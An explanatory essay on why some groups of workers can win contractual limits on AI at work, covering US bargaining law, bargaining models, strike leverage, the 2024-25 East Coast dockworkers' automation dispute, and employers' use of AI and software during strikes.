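# Which workers can win limits on AI at work, and why their bargaining power differs

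## What workers bargain over when they bargain about AI

Unless a law or contract says otherwise, an employer decides whether to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into a workplace, which tasks to give it, and what happens to the people who did those tasks. Some groups of workers have won limits on AI deployment, which are binding rules on whether, where or on what terms their employer may use AI. A limit can be as weak as a duty to warn staff before a new system goes live, or as strong as a ban.

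In the United States, where Congress has made little progress on rules for AI at work, many of these limits come from union contracts. The NewsGuild, a union of journalists and other media staff, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms, according to its president in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. Actors in the union SAG-AFTRA can refuse to let a producer replace them with an AI copy. Staff at ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, get notice of new AI tools and can negotiate before the tools are introduced. But nearly 90 percent of the US workforce, about 130 million people, has no union representation, and so no union contract that could include such limits.

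Having a union does not guarantee a contract that limits AI. For Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), YouGov interviewed 1,634 union members in early 2025. About 38 percent reported at least one contract provision on electronic monitoring or automated management, which is only one category of AI use. That figure is rough because more than 40 percent did not know what their contract said on the subject.

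Bargaining power is the obvious candidate to explain why some workers have limits on AI and others do not. It is the ability to get terms closer to what one wants because refusal would hurt the other side more. The situation of workers who have no such power shows what it has to achieve.

### Who decides by default

US employees without a union generally have no legal right to be heard before their employer automates part of their job. In most states, the employer can also dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A company can consult its staff or publish a policy on responsible AI, but it can later drop the policy.

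A collective agreement is harder to drop. It is a written contract between a union and one or more employers that sets pay, hours and other terms for everyone in a bargaining unit, the defined group of jobs the union negotiates for. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is the federal agency that oversees bargaining in most of the private sector. An employer must sign the agreement it has reached and may not then change any term without the union's consent, according to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative (Section 8(d) & 8(a)(5))*.

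The union still has to get its clause into the agreement, and the law gives it limited help. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires employers to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. The employer must meet the union, supply relevant information and consider its proposals with an open mind, but it need not agree to any of them. If good-faith talks end in deadlock, or impasse, the employer may impose its last offer, according to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*.

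An employer can make some business decisions without bargaining because they fall outside the mandatory category. The union may raise these decisions but may not press its demand to impasse. The employer must still bargain over the effects on staff, such as severance pay or transfers. In a recent case reported by Bloomberg Law in *Case* (2026), the Board accepted that Forepeak Steel was free to shut down entirely but found that it had broken the law by not bargaining over the effects on its workers.

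Much therefore depends on whether replacing people with software is a mandatory subject of bargaining, and the argument centers on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), the Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained before contracting out its maintenance work. The same work continued in the same plant, the company invested no capital, and it wanted to cut labor costs, an issue the justices thought well suited to bargaining.

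In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the employer, a cleaning company that was losing money at a Brooklyn nursing home where it employed about 35 people. When the home would not restore a weekly fee that had dropped from $500 to $250, the company quit the contract and gave its workers three days' notice. The workers had voted for a union four months earlier, and the company refused the union's request for time to talk. Seven of the nine justices held that the company had to bargain over the effects of quitting the contract but not over the decision to quit. They reasoned that bargaining over such decisions should be compulsory only where its benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business, and they worried about giving unions "a powerful tool for achieving delay". In a footnote, they declined to take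 a view on automation.

Lawyers have been trying to answer the question that footnote left open. Kyriakoudes (2024) argues that replacing a unionized workforce with AI is analogous to subcontracting, so *Fibreboard* should govern and employers should have to bargain. The analogy fits some uses of AI well and others poorly. An insurer that rents a chatbot to answer the same customer calls more cheaply looks a lot like the company in *Fibreboard*. A port operator that rebuilds a terminal around automated cranes is investing in a different kind of operation, and a firm that uses AI to make something its staff never made has arguably changed its business. Many employers will want both to do the same work more cheaply and to change their operations. A more literal objection is that the NLRB treats subcontracting as bargainable when it substitutes one group of workers for another on the same work,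 and an AI system is not a group of workers.

The classification matters because an employer that rejects the union's demands on a mandatory subject "must face the union's possible use of strike power", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it. Where only the effects are bargainable, management has already made the decision, and the union is negotiating the terms on which its members leave.

A union can also sign away its right to bargain. Many agreements contain a management-rights clause, which reserves certain decisions to the employer. In December 2024 the Board ruled that such a clause lets the employer act alone only if the union's waiver is "clear and unmistakable", according to the NLRB's *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard*. A looser test, in force since 2019, had made it easier for employers to avoid bargaining. That test may well return. In August 2026 Taft's *A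 New NLRB Majority* called this likely, though the new Republican majority's first reversal of precedent dealt with employee discipline, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. A union that wants a say over AI therefore has good reason to seek a contract that mentions AI explicitly.

### Six limits, from notice to a ban

Contract limits on AI vary a lot in wording, but most fit somewhere on a scale with six steps.

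| Limit | Illustrative clause | What the employer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | "The Employer shall inform the Union in writing 60 days before it introduces an AI system." | Introduce the system on day 61 |
| 2. Consultation or a duty to bargain | "The Employer shall bargain with the Union before it introduces an AI system." | Go ahead once talks reach impasse |
| 3. Consent and payment | "The Employer shall not use a copy of a performer's voice without that performer's written consent and the agreed fee." | Copy anyone who accepts the price |
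| 4. Job guarantees and severance | "The Employer shall not lay off any current employee because of AI", or "shall pay two weeks' wages per year of service to anyone it lays off because of AI." | Automate the tasks and let staff numbers fall as people retire, or pay and dismiss |
| 5. Work reserved for people, or minimum staffing | "The Employer shall staff every shift with at least six operators, whatever equipment it installs." | Give those six people AI tools |
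| 6. Veto or ban | "The Employer shall not introduce fully automated equipment without the Union's written agreement." | Nothing in the area covered, unless the union agrees |

The clauses are ordered by how much control over the decision the employer gives up, not by how much they benefit workers. Someone two years from retirement, for example, might sensibly prefer a large severance payment to a veto.

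Giving notice requires little of an employer, and Equitable Growth found it was the most common provision among the monitoring clauses that union members reported. It still has some value, since a union cannot bargain over software it has not heard of. Lisa Kresge, a researcher at the UC Berkeley Labor Center who has compiled technology provisions from more than 500 union contracts, told Malone in *Automation meets arbitration* that many provisions now concern process, meaning notice, information about how a system works and a formal role in discussing it. WageIndicator's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation in Collective Bargaining Agreements* also lists information and consultation among the topics of agreements from several countries, along with training, data protection and human oversight.

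A clause that obliges the employer to bargain over AI is useful because nobody can be sure that the National Labor Relations Act already requires bargaining over a given use. A US union has to win any stronger protection in negotiations.

Consent differs from the other limits because each worker decides individually whether to give it. An actor who badly needs a part may sign regardless of what colleagues would prefer. According to a summary by the trade site Allwork.Space, SAG-AFTRA's terms combine consent and compensation with notice and bargaining. They cover both digital replicas (AI-made copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness) and synthetic performers, which copy nobody in particular. The terms presumably go beyond consent because there is no obvious person to ask when a performer is synthetic.

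A job guarantee can cover either named workers or a set number of jobs, such as 200. The first kind expires as those workers retire, so the employer still gets the smaller workforce it wanted, only later. The second requires the employer to replace workers who leave. Severance pay protects neither the workers nor the jobs, but it makes layoffs more expensive. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas won extra severance for workers laid off because of technology, and a requirement that employers bargain with it before introducing AI.

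Reserved work and minimum staffing protect the task or the post, whoever fills it. Kresge also finds a mild version in contracts that require a person to make decisions about safety or discipline. In the strongest version, the contract of the International Longshoremen's Association, a dockworkers' union, prohibits fully automated technology, though it may still allow a machine with a human operator somewhere in the process.

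### Outside options and the split

How far up this scale a union gets depends on what would happen if the two sides failed to agree. Suppose a newspaper publisher and its journalists' union would have $10 million a year to divide between profit and pay if they reached an agreement. Without one, the publisher could still make $4 million in profit using freelancers, agency copy and AI-written articles, and the journalists could earn $3 million in other jobs. These amounts are their outside options, and neither side will accept less. The remaining $3 million is the surplus, which exists only if they agree.

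In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing it. He listed some conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet: it wastes nothing, it treats identical parties identically, and it does not depend on the units of measurement or on rejected alternatives. He then proved that only one rule satisfies them all. The parties choose the settlement that maximizes the product of their gains over their outside options. When they are dividing a sum of money, that product is largest when the gains are equal. Later economists allowed for unequal weights, which gives the general form:

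Workers get: *d*ᵂ + *β* × (*V* − *d*ᵂ − *d*ᴱ)

The employer gets: *d*ᴱ + (1 − *β*) × (*V* − *d*ᵂ − *d*ᴱ)

Here *V* is the total under an agreement, *d*ᵂ and *d*ᴱ are the workers' and the employer's outside options, and *β*, a number between 0 and 1, is the workers' share of the surplus. Each side gets its outside option plus a share of what the two sides gain by agreeing.

With *β* at one half, the journalists get $4.5 million and the publisher $5.5 million. If AI improves until the publisher could clear $6 million without them, the surplus shrinks to $1 million and the journalists get $3.5 million. They lose $1 million a year even though the publisher has not replaced anyone. If AI instead stays as it was, but the journalists can cut the publisher's outside option to $2 million by walking out just before an election, the surplus is $5 million and they get $5.5 million.

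Under US law, if bargaining over a mandatory subject reaches an impasse, the employer can impose its last offer. Workers must then work under those terms, strike or leave. If they cannot afford to strike or leave, the right to bargain gives them little more than a chance to discuss the terms.

A limit on AI is one of the things the total can buy. Say a ban on AI-written articles would cost the publisher $800,000 a year and the journalists value it at $500,000. Both sides would do better with no ban and an extra $600,000 in pay. If the journalists valued the ban at $1 million, they would do better to give up some pay and keep it. So strong bargaining power does not by itself predict a ban, and a powerful union may quite rationally take the money. (Whether the reporters it would have hired in ten years' time would make the same trade is another matter.)

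The model leaves out uncertainty about outside options. If both sides knew each other's, they would settle at once without a strike, so some of what happens in actual disputes is each side finding out how long the other can hold on. The effect of AI limits on the total, *V*, is also open to dispute. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argued in a statement quoted by Malone that pay and the economy will both grow more slowly if unions hold back the productivity gains from AI. In the formula, that means a smaller *V*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* bases its pro-union case on the claim that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs. If that is right, giving them a say could make *V* larger. Both arguments could be true of different clauses,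 since 60 days' notice is unlikely to reduce output much, but a ban might.

The sources of bargaining power affect different parts of the formula. Workers' ability to stop work lowers the employer's outside option, most of all when the employer needs the work immediately and has already spent money that depends on it; economists call this hold-up power. Replaceability, meaning how easily the employer can get the same output from a machine, other workers or another site, raises the outside option. Union coverage determines whether workers bargain together, which matters because one journalist walking out alone does a publisher little harm. Licences, property rights and statutes can remove some of the employer's alternatives before talks begin. Enforcement affects the value of whatever the union wins, because a clause is worth little if the employer can ignore it without penalty.

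## The power to stop work

A strike makes it expensive for the employer to carry on without an agreement. Some groups of workers can do serious damage within hours, while others could strike for a month before customers noticed. Much of the difference depends on how much other production relies on their work and when they stop.

### What makes a stoppage expensive

A strike costs an employer most when it can neither store its output beforehand nor make it up afterwards. An airline cannot sell seats on a flight after its date has passed, whereas a furniture factory can fill a warehouse before a strike and run overtime after it. Ports fall in between. When dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts struck in October 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *The Port Strike's Effect on Maritime Commerce* (2024) singled out poultry, pork and fruit as sensitive to delay, while shippers had been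 able to stockpile some goods that need no refrigeration. Analysts at Oxford Economics, cited by Deccan Herald (2024), expected the economy to recover its losses once the strike ended, though each week of the strike would leave a backlog that took a month to clear.

A small group of workers can cause a large loss if everyone else's work depends on theirs. In November 2026 about 250 security guards at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, some 2 percent of their union's workforce there, threatened to strike. The guards control the terminal gates, and the employers expected dockworkers to honor their picket lines. The employers estimated that a strike would disrupt terminals handling roughly 85 percent of Long Beach's cargo and 33 percent of Los Angeles's, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). More than 110 trade groups urged the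 two sides to keep talking, and the guards and employers reached a tentative deal without a strike, according to The Maritime Executive's *LA/Long Beach Terminals Reach Deal With Union Watchmen to Avoid Strike* (2026).

A strike costs an employer more when it leaves expensive equipment idle. A shipping line pays for its vessels and a terminal operator for its cranes whether or not anyone is unloading, whereas a consultancy whose staff walk out has little equipment to pay for. Once an employer has invested in such equipment, workers can use the threat of a strike to demand more, which economists call the hold-up problem. An employer that expects this may invest less.

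Timing can raise all of these costs. The 2024 dock strike began at the start of the harvest and during the peak season for holiday shipping. The guards in California threatened to strike when the ports were handling record volumes and drought at the Panama Canal was diverting extra cargo to them, as The Maritime Executive's *ILWU Watchmen May Strike at LA/Long Beach, With Effects on Half* (2026) reported.

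Large estimates of a strike's daily cost are a poor guide to workers' bargaining power. The Conference Board estimated that the 2024 dock strike could cost the economy $540 million a day (*Port Workers Strike Could Cost Economy $540 Million Per Day*), while J.P. Morgan estimated $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day, some of it recoverable (Fortune, 2024). The strike ended on its third day, and EY's *Economic impact of the ports strike* (2024) then estimated that it would have no visible effect on the US economy.

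These are also estimates of what the economy would lose, and the employers' own losses could be far smaller. Shipping companies were adding surcharges, and the transportation secretary called on them to stop, according to Labor Notes' *Port Strike Ends, Workers Win $24 Wage Increase*. The surcharges could have offset some of the companies' losses from the strike. A manufacturer that runs out of parts puts pressure on the port employers only if it takes its business elsewhere or complains to someone who can pressure them, and it may just as well complain to someone who can end the strike.

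### What makes the threat credible

An employer will concede little to avoid a strike it expects to collapse within days. Strikers lose their wages, so many unions build a strike fund from members' dues. In 2023 the United Auto Workers had about $825 million in its fund and paid strikers $500 a week. If all of its roughly 146,000 members at the three Detroit carmakers had walked out at once, strike pay alone would have emptied the fund in about 11 weeks. The union called out a few plants at a time instead, which kept most members on full pay and left the companies unsure where it would strike next.

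Solidarity matters because it leaves the employer with fewer alternatives. When a bridge collapse shut the port of Baltimore in March 2024, carmakers sent their vehicles through Brunswick, Charleston and New York. The October strike closed those ports too, because dockworkers along the whole coast were bargaining together. The West Coast ports stayed open. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 bars secondary boycotts, in which workers pressure an employer they have no dispute with. West Coast dockworkers therefore could not formally strike in support, as the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, pointed out. They could still join the picket lines in New Jersey, and some did.

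Workers also need a legal right to strike, or the willingness to strike without one. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who strike over pay and conditions, although their employer may hire permanent replacements. Many contracts include a no-strike clause in return for the employer's promises, so workers can usually strike over AI only when the contract expires. The technology can change a good deal before then. Australian dockworkers now face a similar restriction, which comes from the law. Their union believes automation at the port operator DP World could threaten up to a thousand jobs, about 60 percent of the company's dockworkers, but it cannot legally strike until its contract expires in 2028. For now it is running advertisements and asking for a 28-hour week without loss of pay, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back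 on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*.

Many US public employees have no right to strike. Federal law forbids strikes by federal workers, and in 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who struck anyway. Most states also forbid strikes by state and local employees. About a dozen allow some to strike, but generally not police officers or firefighters. In New York, public employees lose two days' pay for each day they strike. These laws make strikes riskier, but workers can still walk out. West Virginia's teachers shut the state's schools for nine days in 2018, though they had no legal right to strike, and won a 5 percent raise.

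Railway and airline workers have a right to strike, but the Railway Labor Act of 1926 delays it. Their contracts do not expire. A union that wants new terms must first negotiate, then go through federal mediation, which has no time limit, and then wait another 30 days. The president can add about 60 more days by appointing an emergency board. Even then, Congress can impose a settlement, as it did on the freight railways in December 2022 after members of four unions had voted the deal down.

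For most other private industries, the main federal limit on strikes is a Taft-Hartley injunction. If a strike threatens national health or safety, the president can ask a court to suspend it for 80 days while the parties keep negotiating. President George W. Bush used this power in 2002, after West Coast port employers locked out their workers, according to JD Supra's *Port Strike*. The union may strike once the 80 days are over, but the delay can be enough to make the threat ineffective. An order in the first days of October 2024 would have kept the East Coast docks working until shortly before Christmas, after both the presidential election and the holiday shipping season. An injunction also carries a risk for employers, because dockworkers ordered back by a court can work very slowly.

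### What a strike threat can buy

By threatening to strike, a union can win limits on AI that would cost the firm less than the strike. Suppose a firm expects an AI system to save it $40 million over the life of a contract. A strike would cost the firm $2 million a day, and the union can hold out for 10 days, so the firm would pay at most $20 million to avoid the strike. The union could therefore win a job guarantee that costs the firm $15 million. It could not win a ban on the system, because that would cost the firm the full $40 million and the firm would do better to sit out the strike.

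In general, a strike threat can win a limit only if

*K* ≤ *c* × *T*

where *K* is what the limit costs the employer, *c* is what a day of strike costs it, and *T* is the number of days the union can last. For a ban, *K* is the whole saving from the technology. The union in the example would need to hold out for 20 days to win one. If a better AI system raised the saving to $80 million, it would need 40. The cost of a job guarantee depends mainly on the wages of the people it covers, and those do not double because the software has improved. So bans get harder to win as AI gets better, and the softer limits on the six-step scale hold up longer. An AI system good enough to keep part of the business running during a strike would also reduce *c*, which makes every limit harder to win.

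A union that badly wants the ban could still win it by giving up other things. If its threat were worth $20 million, it would have to accept pay and other terms worth $20 million less to the workers than the firm would have given them without any threat. Few unions could persuade their members to accept that.

The threat of a strike is also worth more than the strike itself. After five days on strike, the union in the example can threaten only five more, worth $10 million, which is too little to win the $15 million guarantee. The example assumes that every day costs the employer the same, but the first days often cost less because the employer or its customers have stocked up. Moody's Analytics put the daily loss from the dock strike at $500 million early on, rising to as much as $2 billion if it lasted several weeks, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Port Strike Set to Hit U.S. Economy Hard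 in Coming Days*. When daily losses rise like this, a union that can afford to strike for a month has far more than four times the power of one that can afford only a week.

### The East and Gulf Coast dockworkers

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) bargains with a single group of port operators and shipping lines, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), over container work at ports from Maine to Texas. In 2022, the East and Gulf Coast ports handled 60 percent of the containers at US seaports. That makes the ILA about as well placed to stop work as any union in the country. One of its two main demands concerned automation.

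The contract that expired in September 2024 already banned some automation. In 2018 the parties agreed to bar terminals and equipment "devoid of human interaction", FreightWaves reported at the time, and to allow semi-automated equipment only after settling staffing and worker protections. The union came to think this was not enough. In June 2024 it broke off talks because a gate at an Alabama port was processing containers without a worker, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Dockworkers Strike to Stop Automation Seen at Other Ports* (2024). *The dockworkers' strike ends for now* (Brice, 2024) reports that the union's president, Harold Daggett, demanded from the picket line "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation".

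On the eve of the strike, the employers were offering a raise of nearly 50 percent over six years and no change to the automation language, according to USMX (2024). The dockworkers walked out on October 1, in their first coastwide strike since 1977. President Joe Biden kept his promise not to seek a Taft-Hartley injunction, although the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers demanded that he end the strike. With an election five weeks away, he had little to gain from a fight with a union, and his officials pressed the employers to settle instead.

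The strike lasted three days and won the workers a 62 percent raise, which takes top pay from $39 to $63 an hour. In the final year, that is roughly $4.50 an hour more than the employers' last offer. The strike settled nothing on automation, and the parties extended the old contract to January 15, 2025 and postponed the subject.

Talks broke down again in November. The ILA wanted to take back earlier concessions on the semi-automated cranes that stack containers in the yard, while the employers considered those cranes essential to staying competitive, according to Baertlein's (2025) *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday*. In December President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders, publicly opposed port automation, and told USMX officials by phone that he supported the union, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, USMX reach contract agreement on automation, avoiding port strike*. The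 two sides settled on January 8, a day after formal talks resumed and a week before the deadline. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reported.

The technology terms, in USMX's *Master Contract*, run until September 30, 2030.

| Technology | What the contract allows |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Barred |
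| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | Barred |
| New semi-automated yard cranes | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane while the terminal is working both ships and trucks; local talks set staffing when it is working ships only |
| Yard cranes already in use | Allowed, with staffing as it was |
| Other new technology | Allowed after written notice before purchase, then agreement on staffing and protections or, failing that, binding arbitration |
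| Minor technology that changes no jobs or hours | Allowed without that procedure if both sides agree |

Arbitration is the most important of these terms because it means the union can delay the introduction of a semi-automated crane and bargain over who works on it, but cannot veto it. An employer that wants new equipment must negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining issues before they go to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. If every stage runs its full length, the procedure takes about seven months plus the hearing.

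The ban covers less than it seems to, because the contract defines full automation narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction". Daggett argued that the yard cranes are 95 percent automated and need a person only for "the last six feet", when an operator sets the container on a truck, according to FreightWaves' *Union, employers resume war of words in East Coast port contract dispute*. Such a crane is not fully automated under the contract. But the new terms require the operator to control both the vertical and horizontal movement of cargo when a crane serves a ship or a truck.

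The signed contract also ties fewer jobs to new equipment than early accounts suggested. In January, Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported a commitment to one added job per semi-automated crane, including the cranes already in place. The signed text leaves staffing on existing cranes unchanged and guarantees an operator for each new one only while ship and truck work overlap. That is still a gain over the semi-automated terminal at Bayonne, New Jersey, where an employer can have one worker run several cranes by video. A traditional terminal would have at least one operator for every crane.

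The union had asked for an end to semi-automation, and it got a say in how employers introduce it. Daggett told members that the contract provided "full protections against automation". The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025) noted that the Associated Press and Bloomberg instead described a compromise that gave employers more room to introduce technology, and the signed text supports their account.

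Semi-automation has continued since the settlement. At the time, the Port of Virginia was planning to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it had. In August 2025 the ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority, alleging that cranes had been installed at its Norfolk terminal without the consultation the contract requires. The authority replied that its operating company was the employer and that the authority itself had no duty to recognize the contract. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 on largely technical grounds, leaving the union free to file again, according to Chirls in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*.

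This outcome is roughly what the $40 million example predicts. Before the strike, the employers had offered to keep the ban on full automation, which suggests that it was costing them little. A ban on the yard cranes would have denied them a technology they wanted badly, and even this union could not win one. It took money instead, including royalties on every ton of containerized cargo. Previously, the employers had kept half of the amount above a cap. (West Coast dockworkers had made a more sweeping trade of the same kind in 1960.) The match with the example is only suggestive, because nobody outside USMX knows what the cranes were worth to the employers or how long they thought the union could hold out.

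Politics makes the case even harder to interpret. Biden declined to stop the strike, Trump then took the union's side, and Daggett gave Trump "full credit" for the settlement. Daggett had reasons to flatter an incoming president, but Trump's support probably did help, because it made an injunction against another strike look unlikely. A union with the same hold over the docks might well have got less under a hostile White House.

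### Refusing to help

Workers can also stay on the job and decline to help automate it. For example, an insurer that wants software to handle its claims has written procedures, but they leave out much of what experienced adjusters know, such as which repair shops pad their estimates and which rules everybody ignores. The insurer needs its adjusters to explain these things, label examples, and tell the developers where the system goes wrong.

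If the software will save $1 million a month, and will be ready in six months with the adjusters' help or twelve without it, their help is worth up to $6 million to the insurer. They can withhold it without losing pay. A strike threat weakens as the saving from AI grows relative to the cost of a strike, but a bigger saving makes the adjusters' help more valuable because each month of delay costs the insurer more. The TUC, Britain's union federation, stresses the present moment in *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now*.

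Workers can use this kind of leverage only once. After the adjusters have passed on what they know, the insurer no longer needs to pay for it and can easily break any promise that isn't in a contract. The hold-up problem is then reversed, because the workers have made the investment and the employer can exploit it. A union in this position should get the job guarantee signed before the training sessions start.

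The insurer may also not need the adjusters' active help. Recorded calls, old case files and logs of what adjusters do on their screens contain much of the same knowledge, and an employer that already holds them can use them to train a system. It can also pay a few adjusters to cooperate. A strike can survive some workers crossing the picket line, but two or three adjusters might be able to tell the developers everything they need. The leverage should last longer where the work keeps changing, since new products and new kinds of fraud will require fresh corrections, though correcting a system takes fewer people than doing the work did.

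US law gives strikers more protection than employees who stay on the payroll while refusing some of their duties or deliberately working slowly. Employers can generally discipline or dismiss these employees. But an employer will find it much harder to prove that an adjuster withheld useful knowledge than to prove a refusal or slowdown.

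## How replaceable the workers are

An employer can safely ignore a strike threat if it can easily replace the strikers. The more time it has to arrange replacements, the better they are likely to be.

| Replacement | During a strike | Over several years |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | Software and equipment the employer already has, or can start using in a day | Systems built and tested for the job |
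| Other workers | Managers, temporary staff, colleagues who cross the picket line | Trained recruits, contractors |
| Another site | Spare capacity at plants, ports or offices that are still open | A new plant, possibly abroad |

The employer's options for replacing workers during a strike determine how much it loses each day. Its longer-term options determine whether it will still need these workers when the contract runs out. A group of workers can be in a strong position in the short term and a weak one in the long term, or the reverse, and a determined employer may put up with poor replacements for a long time. When President Reagan dismissed the striking air traffic controllers in 1981, supervisors and military controllers kept a reduced flight schedule running, and the government then spent years training new staff.

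### Exposure and replaceability

Researchers often rank occupations by their exposure to AI, roughly the share of their tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. An employer that wants to do without a worker has to cover the whole job, not just the exposed tasks, so high exposure doesn't necessarily mean that workers are about to lose bargaining power.

Suppose AI can do 60 percent of the work of an insurer's ten claims adjusters, and the rest is inspecting damaged houses. If the houses are all in one city, four adjusters can do the remaining work and the insurer can cut six jobs. If each adjuster covers a separate rural district, the insurer may not be able to cut any. Each of the four adjusters left in the city might gain bargaining power, because every claim now depends on an inspection by one of them.

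Workers with little exposure to AI can still be easy to replace. AI does few of an office cleaner's tasks, but the employer can often find another cleaner within a week. Technology can also make workers easier to replace with other people without automating their jobs. London's taxi drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets, but drivers who haven't can use satellite navigation to compete with them.

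### The Marshall-Hicks rules

Economists have a standard account of when a group of workers can raise its pay without losing many jobs. Alfred Marshall set it out in *Principles of Economics* (1890), using plasterers on a building site as an example, and John Hicks corrected it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). A raise costs a group few jobs when:

- the employer cannot easily use something else in place of the group's labor;
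- customers keep buying the product when its price rises;
- the group's pay is a small share of total costs;
- the alternatives are in short supply, so that they get more expensive as the employer turns to them.

The rules also apply to limits on AI. A minimum staffing clause, for example, makes the group's work more expensive, just as a raise would.

If the employer can buy as much of everything else as it wants at the going price, which is roughly true of software subscriptions, the last condition gives the workers no protection. The others then fit into one formula:

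Elasticity of demand for the group's labor = (1 − *k*)*s* + *kn*

The elasticity is the percentage of jobs the group loses for each 1 percent rise in its pay. The group's share of costs is *k*. The ease of substitution, *s*, measures how strongly the employer shifts to other inputs when the group becomes more expensive relative to them. The elasticity of product demand, *n*, is the percentage of sales the employer loses for each 1 percent rise in the product's price. So (1 − *k*)*s* is the job loss from substitution, and *kn* is the job loss from lower sales when the product's price rises.

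If a group accounts for 5 percent of costs (*k* = 0.05) and is hard to replace (*s* = 0.1), in an industry where *n* is 1.2, the elasticity is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.155, so a 10 percent raise reduces the group's jobs by about 1.6 percent. If AI then raises *s* to 2, the elasticity becomes 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 1.96, and the same raise reduces them by nearly 20 percent.

Marshall thought a small share of costs protected workers, because even a large raise for plasterers barely changes the price of a house. Hicks showed that this holds only while *n* is greater than *s*. The same numbers for a group with half of all costs show the reversal:

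| Elasticity when *n* = 1.2 | Group is 5% of costs | Group is 50% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to substitute (*s* = 0.1) | 0.155 | 0.65 |
| Easy to substitute (*s* = 2) | 1.96 | 1.60 |

When a group of workers is hard to replace, it loses jobs mainly through lost sales, and a small group loses few because it has little effect on the product's price. When a group is easy to replace, the employer can use more of other inputs instead. Replacing part of a group that does half the work takes a lot more of those inputs, but replacing part of a group that does a twentieth of it takes hardly any more, so nearly all of the adjustment is a cut in that group's jobs. By making workers easier to replace, AI can therefore turn a group's small share of costs from an advantage into a weakness. The 250 guards who nearly stopped the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach have this advantage while nobody else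 can run the gates, because meeting their demands costs little. If cameras and software could run the gates, replacing the guards would also cost little.

Whether *n* or *s* is larger also determines what happens to jobs when AI gets cheaper and pay stays the same. Cheaper inputs lower the product's price and raise sales, but they also encourage the employer to use them in place of workers. If everything except the group's labor became 10 percent cheaper, the small group's jobs would increase by about 10 percent with *s* at 0.1 and fall by about 8 percent with *s* at 2.

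This analysis is more useful for organizing the question than for forecasting. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and *s* is hard to estimate for a technology that keeps improving. The formula also assumes that the employer has time to adjust, but employers have very little time during a strike.

### AI during a strike

In the earlier strike example, a firm lost $2 million a day and the union could hold out for 10 days, so the threat was worth up to $20 million. Suppose the strikers are just as united and give up the same wages, but AI now keeps three quarters of the firm's output going during a strike, and the firm's losses fall in proportion. Each day then costs the firm $500,000, and the threat is worth up to $5 million. To win the $15 million job guarantee it could previously have won, the union would now have to hold out for 30 days.

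The share of tasks AI can do may differ from the share of output a firm can keep producing during a strike. A call center whose AI can handle three quarters of its calls can keep answering those. A car plant with robots at three quarters of its stations cannot finish a car unless people staff the rest, but it needs only a quarter as many people to fill in, and its managers might be enough. The work AI cannot do may also bring in more than its share of revenue. If the missing quarter of output brings in half the firm's revenue, the threat in the example is worth $10 million.

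A strike also gives the employer a reason to try uses of AI that it would not otherwise risk. If the AI does the work well enough, the strikers return to an employer that knows it can manage with fewer of them, but if it fails, they return with more bargaining power. Unions therefore have good reason to restrict the use of AI during strikes before the technology works well, as SAG-AFTRA has done for digital replicas.

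Employers can start experimenting with AI tools that weren't built for the job. In the spring of 2024, when graduate students who teach at Boston University were on strike, the dean of arts and sciences emailed professors about how to keep classes on track. He suggested combining discussion sections, setting alternative assignments, and using tools like ChatGPT to give feedback or "facilitate 'discussion'" on readings, according to Jacobin's *US Unions Take on Artificial Intelligence*. After students and faculty protested, the university denied that it or the dean believed AI could replace teaching assistants.

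One email is weak evidence that AI could do the strikers' jobs, but a substitute can be useful during a strike even if it is much worse than the strikers. Few universities would want a chatbot to run seminars permanently, but some might accept clumsy feedback on essays for a few weeks if that let students finish the semester.

Software can also help an employer bring in other people or use other sites, even if it cannot do the strikers' work itself. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 documents on union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. It found that employers used digital tools to recruit replacements, to send orders to other locations, and to make the replacements' work easier with data the strikers had created. Amazon covered for strikers through Flex, its app for gig workers, who probably did not know they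 were replacing anyone. Boston University's course software gave the university access to much of the striking teachers' course data.

The study is more useful for showing how these tools work than for judging how often they succeed. Reiber and colleagues chose campaigns in which technology was already known to matter, and they deliberately left out employers' statements. The first author had also helped organize the union at Boston University.

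### Hyundai and the Atlas robot

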